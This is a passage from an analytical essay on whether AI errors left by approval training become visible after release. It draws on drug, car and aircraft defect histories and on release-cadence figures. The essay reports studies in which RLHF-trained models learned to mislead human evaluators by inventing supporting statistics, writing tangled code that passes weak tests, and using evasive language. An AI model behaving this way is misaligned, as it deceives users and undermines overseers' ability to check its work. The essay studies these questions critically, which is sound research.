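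An AI company could also pay people to check a random sample of outputs instead of waiting for complaints. If one output in a thousand is faulty and reviewers recognise half of the faulty ones they read, a sample of 6,000 gives them a 95% chance of catching at least one. Any large AI company can afford that, and the audit can find faults that users would never complain about. But reviewers who know no more than the original raters, and read as quickly, may recognise far fewer than half of the faulty outputs.

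The formula also assumes, too optimistically, that the company knows the normal level of complaints exactly. In practice, that level shifts as the product, the users and the news change. A drift of 1% from month to month is 100 reports a day, so a fault that adds 10 a day may never stand out, however long the company waits. A habit learned in training is also present from the day of release, so the company has no earlier period without it for comparison. The company can compare the new model with its predecessor, but the predecessor may have learned the same habit from similar raters.

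### Release dates and adoption in late 2026

The time a company has to watch a model before replacing it sets a practical limit on these calculations, and that time has become much shorter. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology press article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Anthropic alone released one every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was due to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, after 174 days.

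Replacing models frequently could support the objection, because a fault peculiar to one model disappears with that model, even if nobody noticed it. But if the next model has the same fault, the company may have to restart its count, because a new model changes what people complain about. A fault that takes 25 days to stand out would then be found, on average, about a day before Anthropic's next release. A fault that takes 60 days might persist through several models without standing out in any of them.

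Customers also switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, which routes requests from other firms' applications to AI models. Models had a half-life of six weeks (presumably the time a model takes to lose half its traffic), and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. GLM 5.2, for example, was among the most heavily used models on Vercel's service two weeks after its release (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026).

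In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimated that a leading model keeps its lead for 41 days on average. But *Model Release Exhaustion*, also by Tunguz, reports that 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a similar routing service, went to models that were not state of the art. Many customers evidently prefer cheaper models, but a cheap model can be brand new, so this is weak evidence that they are waiting for models to have a track record.

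Chatbot users often have even less say in the decision. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and 200 million of that increase came within two months, according to ClawBeat's summary. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default model, a large share of these people will start using the new one without choosing to.

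None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly for consequential work. The figures count users and text, and a billion people asking about recipes would not endanger society. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, and a model less than two months old has had little time to do that. People presumably trust it because they trusted the previous version. That may be reasonable for its abilities, but Shah warns that harmful tendencies can change a good deal between versions, so the previous version is a poor guide to the new one's faults.

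Some people in the industry now want more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out five principles for legislation, one of which would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Under the central passage, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A government agency could lengthen the wait.

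Amodei wants to prevent runaway self-improvement, but the wait would also help with approval gaming. A model that writes or grades training material for its successor could pass on its own persuasive mistakes, and the wait would give people some time to find them first. The proposal restricts only the model's use in improving other models, so the public could use it and complain about it during the wait.

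Anthropic has started with smaller steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

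Rearranging the noise formula gives z√(B/t), the smallest number of genuine reports a day that would stand out within a wait of t days. The table keeps the threshold z at five standard deviations and compares 10,000 unrelated reports a day with the 100 that might remain after sorting.

| Time available | Genuine reports a day needed, unsorted | Genuine reports a day needed, sorted |
|---|---|---|
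| 14 days (Anthropic's experimental wait) | 134 | 13 |
| 26 days (average gap between Anthropic's models, second half of 2026) | 98 | 10 |
| 60 days (lower end of Amodei's proposal) | 65 | 6 |
| 90 days (upper end of Amodei's proposal) | 53 | 5 |
| 174 days (planned life of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT) | 38 | 4 |

Waiting 90 days instead of 14 lets people detect faults that cause about two fifths as many reports. The gain is modest because the number of reports needed for detection falls only with the square root of the waiting time. Sorting the reports helps more than any of these waits, and a good audit might help even more. Waiting is most valuable if people use the time to look for faults.

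Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, favours much longer delays for other reasons. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the waits would allow a few extra weeks or months for complaints, lawsuits and regulatory action.

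If a fault's consequences took a year to show, they would appear only after every period in the table had ended. Someone who got bad advice of this kind from GPT-5.5 on its release day would find out in April 2027, more than six months after the model was due to leave ChatGPT. It would be too late to repair GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, and the useful question would be whether its successors were giving the same advice.

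## How quickly have defects in ordinary products been found?

Some defects in ordinary products are found quickly, but others killed people for a decade before a recall, or never caused an accident that anyone could identify. People who compare AI errors to product defects usually assume that the defects are found quickly. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay that is otherwise pessimistic about testing AI, treats car safety as an enviable model. Engineers crash test cars, drivers discover steering faults on quiet roads, and the worst outcome tends to be "a handful of accidents, followed by a recall".

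### Medicines

Drug companies test medicines on people before selling them, but regulators still discover serious risks afterwards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of them later had a safety event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were safety announcements and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years. Events were more common among medicines the FDA approved close to its own deadline.

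*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, found that the FDA had taken safety-related action on 23% of 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019. A 2007 law gave the agency stronger powers to monitor medicines in use. Among medicines on which the FDA acted within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. But the change was not statistically significant over the whole follow-up period. Even 1.8 years is nearly four times as long as the planned life of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

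Doernberg and colleagues found that medicines for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first action, after adjusting for other differences. The most likely reason is that few people take them, which fits the earlier calculation that defects are found sooner in more widely used products.

Withdrawals take longer. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that companies or regulators had taken off the market. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch to first withdrawal was 10 years. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to withdrawal was three years, and it was no shorter for medicines whose side effects were reported sooner. Newer medicines seem to have been withdrawn faster, partly because the list ends in 2013.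 A medicine launched in 2005 could appear in it only if it was withdrawn within eight years.

Some of this delay is reasonable, since a first report may be one doctor's suspicion, and a regulator who acted on every suspicion would deprive patients of good medicines. But finding a fault early has not reliably led to fixing it early.

Doctors also leave most side effects unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported. For serious reactions in hospitals, the figure was 95%.

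A low reporting rate does not necessarily defeat the visibility premise. In the earlier table, users reported only 1% of the outputs with the most visible fault, and the company still had enough reports within a day. A regulator can detect a side effect from reports of 6% of cases if the reports clearly concern the same thing. The greater danger is that nobody recognises the cases as side effects.

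### A common illness and a rare one

Regulators in Europe and the United States approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken it by then.

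An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the harm. One trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, so a doctor with 50 patients on the drug might have seen one more than usual. In Moslemzadeh and colleagues' study of British users who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, the patients' average age was 74, and 43% already had cardiovascular disease. A doctor doesn't look for an unusual explanation when such a patient has a heart attack.

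The World Health Organization keeps an international register of suspected side effects. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that the register received its first report of a heart attack linked to Vioxx in late 2003. The reports did not cross the usual statistical threshold for an alarm until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The register eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% of them concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity about the danger prompted the reports, which should have come early enough to reveal it.

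An earlier warning came in June 2000, when the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. People explained the gap by supposing that naproxen protected the heart. The trial compared only these two drugs, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) added more comparisons, using the records of a large Californian health organisation. It found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on Vioxx than on celecoxib, its most common alternative, and that naproxen gave no protection. The study appeared five months after Vioxx was taken off the market.

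Medical records could have given an earlier warning because they contain both prescriptions and heart attacks, whether or not anyone suspects a connection. Patadia and colleagues found a strong signal in European records from the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients with themselves at earlier dates and found one within two years of the launch. A more conventional comparison between patients took three years. Both teams knew in hindsight which drug and illness to examine, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have been watching thousands of pairs of drugs and illnesses and getting false alarms from many of them.

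Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. This figure is probably too high, because it applies the trial's excess rate to all 80 million users, while their British data show a clear rise in risk only after more than three months of continuous use. But even a tenth of it, 130,000 heart attacks and strokes, would be a lot of harm for doctors to overlook.

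By contrast, CDC and FDA (2021) recommended a pause in the use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on 13 April 2021, about six weeks after the United States authorised it. They did so because of six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. The six women had a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The two conditions don't ordinarily occur together. The symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection, and European reports about a similar vaccine had already alerted doctors. Vioxx caused a far larger number of heart attacks, but because heart attacks are common, it took five years to stop its use.

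### An ignition switch and an airliner

General Motors (GM) fitted several small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while driving. The engine would then cut out, and the air bags would not open in a crash. Korosec (2015), in *Ten times more deaths linked to faulty switch than GM first reported*, dates the first internal report to 2001, before the first of the cars went on sale. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths, but the lawyer who ran its compensation fund accepted claims for 124.

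GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled. Valukas (2014) testified in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that they did not consider this a safety issue, because those investigating it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the air bags. They therefore argued about whether a repair was worth the money. Other staff later investigated the air bags but did not connect them to the ignition switch.

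Comparing old and new switches was an obvious step that could have linked the switch to the air bag failures. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stiffer version but kept the old part number. CBS News reported that another engineer, who was tracking the air bag failures, noticed that they stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether the switch had changed. The engineer who had approved the change told GM's investigators that he had not made one. Only in 2013 did an expert working for a victim's lawyer take old and new switches apart and prove that the part had changed. So the people responsible for an ignition switch can conceal its faults, even though the switch itself cannot.

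The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had the information too. According to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, the agency received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between 2003 and the recall, though not all concerned the switch. One driver wrote in 2005 that the slightest touch on the switch would shut off the car while it was moving. Contractors had categorized an earlier complaint about the same fault under headlights.

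By 2014 NHTSA was receiving about 330 complaints per working day across all vehicles. One employee, who spent half the day on other work, judged each complaint in seconds and set aside about 90% of them. The employee estimated that half to three quarters of complaints listed the wrong part. These problems weaken the suggestion that a company can find faults that are hard to detect by sorting reports by subject, although a language model would probably sort them better than a hurried person.

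NHTSA also had no base case, meaning an estimate of what its statistical tests would show if there were no defect, so it could not tell a trend from chance. Yet in 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a single fatal crash searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about the same model switching off on the road, and concluded that the key position had probably stopped the air bags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report that year and missed the connection between the key position and the air bags.

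Aviation authorities dealt with the Boeing 737 MAX much faster. The fault lay largely in software that could push the aircraft's nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. As JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft that month.

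Nobody can overlook an airliner that crashes within minutes of take-off, and investigators examine every such crash. Even so, airlines went on flying the aircraft after the first crash, while the FAA issued an emergency directive and carried out a risk analysis. In its final report, the House Transportation Committee described that analysis as "gambling with the public's safety".

The defect found faster killed nearly three times as many people as GM's compensation fund counted for the one found more slowly, because each of the two crashes killed more than 150.

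### Leaded petrol

The victims of each of these products could eventually be counted, but in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm without countable victims. Lead solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Wentworth argues that no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed the damage. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population.

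His word for the problems, "nonobvious", fits only the slow harm. Everyone knew that lead was poisonous, and the deaths of refinery workers making the additive in 1924 caused an outcry and interrupted sales. The lower doses that reached everybody else did harm that was much harder to see. They made children slightly less intelligent, but parents couldn't tell from a child's test score that it would otherwise have been higher. Almost everyone breathed the fumes, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison.

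Wentworth anticipates the reply that anything able to destroy humanity would be more conspicuous. He accepts that dead bodies draw attention, but asks about products that make people more stupid or aggressive, as lead did. Such a product could also weaken the judgment people need to notice the damage. The history of lead partly supports the objection, since scientists established the harm and governments removed the lead. But the removal came after two or more generations had grown up with it.

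### What made detection fast or slow

Five conditions account for most of the difference between these cases:

- a distinctive injury, which people do not mistake for ordinary bad luck;
- a short delay between using the product and being hurt;
- a known cause, so that whoever sees the injury has a reason to suspect the product;
- a central register, where somebody can put scattered cases together;
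- a comparison group of similar people who did not use the product, or used a different version.

| Product | Distinctive injury | Delay | Known cause | Central register | Comparison group | Time from launch to withdrawal, pause or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | yes | 6 to 13 days | suspected | yes | hardly needed | about 6 weeks |
| Boeing 737 MAX | yes | minutes | after the first crash | yes | hardly needed | about 2 years |
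| Vioxx | no | often months | suspected, then explained away | yes, but nearly empty | available, but misread | about 5 years |
| GM ignition switch | only to an expert | unpredictable | only in part | yes, but badly sorted | hidden by the part number | more than 10 years |
| Leaded petrol | no | years | disputed at low doses | no | few people unexposed | decades |

The vaccine and the airliner met the first two conditions, and the slow cases mostly did not. When an injury is strange and immediate, a few reports are enough for even a mediocre system to respond. Registers and comparison groups matter most when the injury is ordinary or late, and people then have to analyse them well. Five products are too few to prove this, but the detection formulas given earlier lead to the same result, because a distinctive injury has hardly any background noise.

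### Advice, code and analysis

Computer code comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Crashes are conspicuous, often happen at once, and usually produce an error message that identifies the line at fault. Programmers keep records of bugs and can run the previous version for comparison. But a security hole in the same program may meet none of the first three conditions.

Bad advice is more like Vioxx, because the harms it causes also happen without it. Someone who follows a chatbot's poor pension advice ends up with less money than they might have had, but so do many people who took good advice before a bad year. Poor medical advice often prolongs an illness, but illnesses can also last longer than they should without it. The person may also have consulted a friend, a search engine and a doctor, and so have no particular reason to blame the chatbot.

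An AI company can keep an excellent record of who received which advice, but it usually has no record of what happened to them next. Researchers could find the risk of Vioxx in medical records because those records showed both who took the drug and what happened to them afterward. Doing the same for a chatbot would require linking conversations to later health or bank records, which many users would reasonably refuse. Following a few thousand volunteers would be more practical, and might be enough to find errors that are common and fairly serious.

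How quickly an error in analysis is found depends on whether anyone checks the work. A reader who compares a summary of evidence with its source can catch a misstatement immediately. If nobody does, the misstatement becomes one of many influences on a manager's decision, and a bad result months later will not reveal it. Errors in forecasts are easier to find, because events eventually show whether the forecasts were right.

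AI companies have one advantage over drug companies after launch. They can give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users at almost no cost, which makes a better comparison group than any the Vioxx researchers had. But the comparison needs a measure of harm other than approval, or it will favor the more persuasive version. Companies also need to change a model's name whenever they change the model. Otherwise outside investigators, like GM's, would struggle to explain why failures had stopped or started.

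### Reaching every user at once

GM had to get about 2.6 million cars to dealers. A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours, without relying on customers to respond to a recall notice. Car and drug manufacturers can't do this, and it is a real point in favour of correctability.

The same arrangement can deliver a fault to everyone within hours. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues used, patients took more Vioxx in the first three months of 2004 than in all of 2000. Because use grew gradually, researchers had years when relatively few people were at risk, though they made little use of that time. A new default model in a popular chatbot may have no such period.

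Companies can release a model to a small share of users first. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* notes that for ordinary software, such a trial will probably find most of the bugs, though not all. If 1% of users try a model for two weeks, they should expose a fault that crashes programs before it reaches the other 99%, but the trial will be too short to show whether the model's pension advice was good.

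Stopping a product can also be much quicker than repairing it. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but it was still grounded 18 months later, when regulators were preparing to let it return, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* (2020). The fault was in software, but repairing it still took a long time because people had to be satisfied that the new version was safe. Airlines could wait because they had other aircraft.

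Replacing a model also leaves its earlier outputs in place. If a model writes insecure code in March and the company corrects the model in April, the March code keeps running in other people's payroll systems and hospitals until somebody finds it. Customers may need years to find everything they made with the model, even though the company can fix the model itself in an afternoon.

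## Can people see the errors that approval training leaves?

Wentworth argues that approval training favours faults that are hard to notice, because it removes the errors that judges see and keeps the ones they miss. Nobody selected the faults in Vioxx or the GM ignition switch for being hard to notice. If Wentworth is right, a company could see complaints about its model fall while the harm that nobody complains about grows.

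### Silencing the error messages

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive worried about errors in the company's programs. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. Developers soon stop writing code that reports problems, so the programs fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers are no better off, and probably become worse off as undetected problems pile up.

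Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, with a person's judgment in place of the dashboard. He accepts that it will fix some problems in the short term, but he expects it to hide others, even in a model that isn't very capable. He also thinks a company will probably see early warning signs, train the model until they disappear, and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the underlying problem.

The argument combines two processes, filtering and disguise. In filtering, training removes plain errors and leaves subtle ones alone. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors a day, 700 plain and 300 subtle, and users notice 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They notice 660 errors and miss 340. If training removes 90% of the plain errors and none of the subtle ones, 370 remain. Users now notice only a quarter of the errors instead of two thirds, but they miss 277 instead of 340. Users should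 welcome this change even though the average error is harder to see.

Now suppose that half of the 630 plain errors that vanished actually became subtle ones. Those answers are still wrong, but they now have a confident tone and a citation. Users then notice about 125 errors a day and miss about 560. Complaints have fallen by four fifths, while the number of unnoticed errors has risen by two thirds. Wentworth's developers disguised their errors in this way, and his argument depends on RLHF doing the same.

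Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between worlds where people can find and fix problems and worlds where they cannot. Ngo wrote that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it might raise a developer's chances up to a point and then stop helping. He tended to think this would be enough for humanity to survive, provided developers did not overuse RLHF.

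Wentworth answered that extra research on RLHF would matter only if ordinary repair by customers and engineers would otherwise narrowly fail, and he considered such cases rare enough to ignore. He also said he was nearly certain that relying on trial and error would fail for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Ngo pointed out that this left almost no chance that ordinary repair would succeed, so Wentworth did not really think both outcomes were likely. Wentworth agreed that this was fair and said he had tried to give the argument with the fewest assumptions.

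Wentworth and Ngo were mainly arguing about what safety researchers should work on, but Ngo's point about degree also matters for the objection. Wentworth gives a good reason to expect some disguise, but he supports his near-certainty with analogies, which cannot show how much disguise there is. Ngo also pointed out that Wentworth quotes Christiano at length, although Christiano thinks the problem is much less likely to be fatal than Wentworth does.

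Wentworth also considers the reply that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with the abilities people had in the 20th century. This partly concedes the objection, since it means hiding errors is not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe.

### What paid evaluators missed

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of unplanned disguise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a puzzle, and about 34 tests checked whether the program worked.

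Wen's team trained small models, with about seven billion weights each, on three signals. Two came from reward models for the questions, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and a more general one trained on the preferences of users who compared chatbots on a public website. The third, for the programs, depended on passing the two easiest tests. The team chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

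People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew the programming language well judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. All the judges earned more for correct judgments.

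| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators would have done better by tossing a coin.

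The last column is the most important for Wentworth's argument. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People became more likely to accept the wrong answers to these questions, which means that training disguised errors. Filtering alone could make the average remaining error harder to see by removing the obvious ones, but it can't explain this result.

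Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence in their arguments. The trained model invented statistics that supported its answer and argued consistently, while the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model also wrote programs with more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up trying to follow them and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

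The evaluators had not become lazier. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Even so, evaluators rejected about a third of the wrong answers and about half of the wrong programs. If user complaints fell in the same proportion as these rejections, a company would need about two or three times as long to tell the fault from background noise. That delay is serious, but very low visibility would lengthen the time a hundredfold or more. However, the evaluators were paid to find mistakes, and most users are not looking for them.

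The time limit also affects how far the results generalize. Hardly anyone can read 4,000 words in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. Wen's team did not study experts or people with more time, who would presumably have caught more errors. But people often ask an AI model about a long document to avoid reading it, which puts them in much the same position as the evaluators.

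In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the models misled people much less often when they were wrong. On the question-answering task, the models' arguments were no longer very convincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This favours the objection because it suggests that a better training signal prevents most errors from being disguised. But Wen's team had that signal only because other people had already worked out the right answers without a time limit.

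They also tried to detect the wrong programs from activity inside the model. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had merely learned from the flawed reward. The objection is usually stronger when the model isn't scheming, but here the lack of scheming may have made detection harder. A model with a bad habit may lack the internal representation of sabotage that a model deliberately sabotaging code may have.

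### A faulty experiment or a realistic one?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present the main challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the question task and found that the training had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. They had another AI model check the shortened passages, and it classified between 86% and 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received no passage. The model in training usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so the training could reward little except persuasiveness.

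Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on the missing information and was also sensitive to the other changes.

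They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three training signals. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, because training cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment, so the programming result is now the strongest of the three. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

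Wen's team said that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges often lack the time or the means to check. This reason has some merit, but the original paper did not mention it and described the training as standard. A competent developer who could supply the passage would do so, so the experiment is poor evidence about tasks where developers can show judges what they need to know. It is better evidence about tasks where nobody can, such as a question that would take an expert a month to settle, and people may want help most with such tasks.

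*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. In the Marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the study counted: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unsupported claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. The increases were smaller in a test of political neutrality, ranging from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words. These results support the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, but the study did not measure how much harm the misleading language did.

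### When the truth comes out

Whether people can see an error depends partly on how soon its effects appear. Some errors show up immediately, as when a program crashes or fails a test. Approval training should be good at removing these, and users report many of those that remain. But people see such an error only if they run the right test, and the evaluators who wrote a few simple tests missed programs that failed most of the full set.

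Other errors show up only later. A forecast that house prices will rise looks fine until they fall. In a more alarming example from Wentworth, an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works as advertised, and people share the plans online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb until someone makes one. Raters usually finish with an output within minutes, so ordinary approval training doesn't reward a model for avoiding harm that appears a year later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight during training. This could help when developers can predict the consequences well enough to simulate them, but they could hardly have simulated the bomb without already having thought of it.

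Some errors show only in aggregate. A chatbot might recommend surgery for back pain slightly more often than the evidence justifies. Each recommendation would be defensible, and no single patient's result would prove it wrong, but a count of thousands of recommendations would reveal the skew. Raters who compare two answers to one question therefore cannot penalise this kind of error.

Wen's experiment contained an error like this. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of the questions. They then found that the model the original training had started from answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known. Anyone reading a single answer would have seen a letter and an argument, and roughly half the letters would have been right. Counting the letters across many answers was enough to find the problem,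 but someone had to think of doing it.

People may never detect some errors. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, points out that AI can produce self-consistent theories of quantum gravity that nobody can test. Observing the relevant effects would require machines far beyond present technology. A mistake in such a theory would hurt hardly anyone, but the same difficulty arises in politics, where a government that takes an AI model's advice on a war or a constitution never sees what would have happened otherwise.

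The objection holds only if the dangerous errors show early enough, or leave a pattern that somebody is likely to look for. Large harms are usually easier to notice than small ones. A mistake that fools most users may also be obvious to a nurse or a tax lawyer, and a popular chatbot has many of both among its users. Wentworth would reply that people who spot mistakes in their own field tend to forget them when they read about other fields, and that choosing the right expert is difficult without expertise. Each chatbot answer also usually goes to one person, so the tax lawyer may never see the bad tax advice that the nurse received.

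### Machines that find human errors

The best reply to Wentworth is that people no longer have to look for errors unaided. The clearest case is mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, however confident the prose. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Some critics complained that the manuscript was hard to understand, as 虎嗅网 reports, but independent researchers and the Lean community confirmed the result.

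Wentworth compares people who take advice from AI to a medieval lord watching a technologist make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, another that it will let him see distant places, and he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. If the dispute were about a theorem, he could settle it with a proof checker. He would still have to check that the formal statement meant what he thought it meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

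In physics, AI has solved research problems without a formal checker. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from experts. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it argued that the humans had made the mistakes. The experts then found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

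Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the faulty solutions. He told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his old papers a day to check for errors, and that it returns comments on nearly all of them. Some of the comments may be trivial, but a careful expert evidently finds them worth reading. The benchmark problems had cost less than $3 each on average, so such checking is affordable well beyond physics.

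Humans make more of these mistakes than one might expect. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine 152 apparent model failures on three public collections of physics problems. In 148 of them, the fault lay in the question, the official answer or the automatic grading. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is equal.

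These results strongly support the visibility premise, at least where an answer is definitely right or wrong. But people re-examined only the cases in which the model and the official answer disagreed. If a model and an expert had made the same mistake, the grader would have marked the answer correct and nobody would have looked again. Ansari and colleagues chose their 152 cases from questions on which one model had failed every attempt, so they could not have found such shared mistakes.

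The errors that remain in strong models may also be harder to spot. In the physics test, weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would have found obvious, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four. Chandra and colleagues describe the errors of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as subtle. In one case, Opus took its starting values from a relevant published paper instead of using the ones specified in the question. Opus made only a few errors, so this is weak evidence of a trend, and greater ability could explain such a trend without any effect from approval training.

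### Can the checker have the same blind spot?

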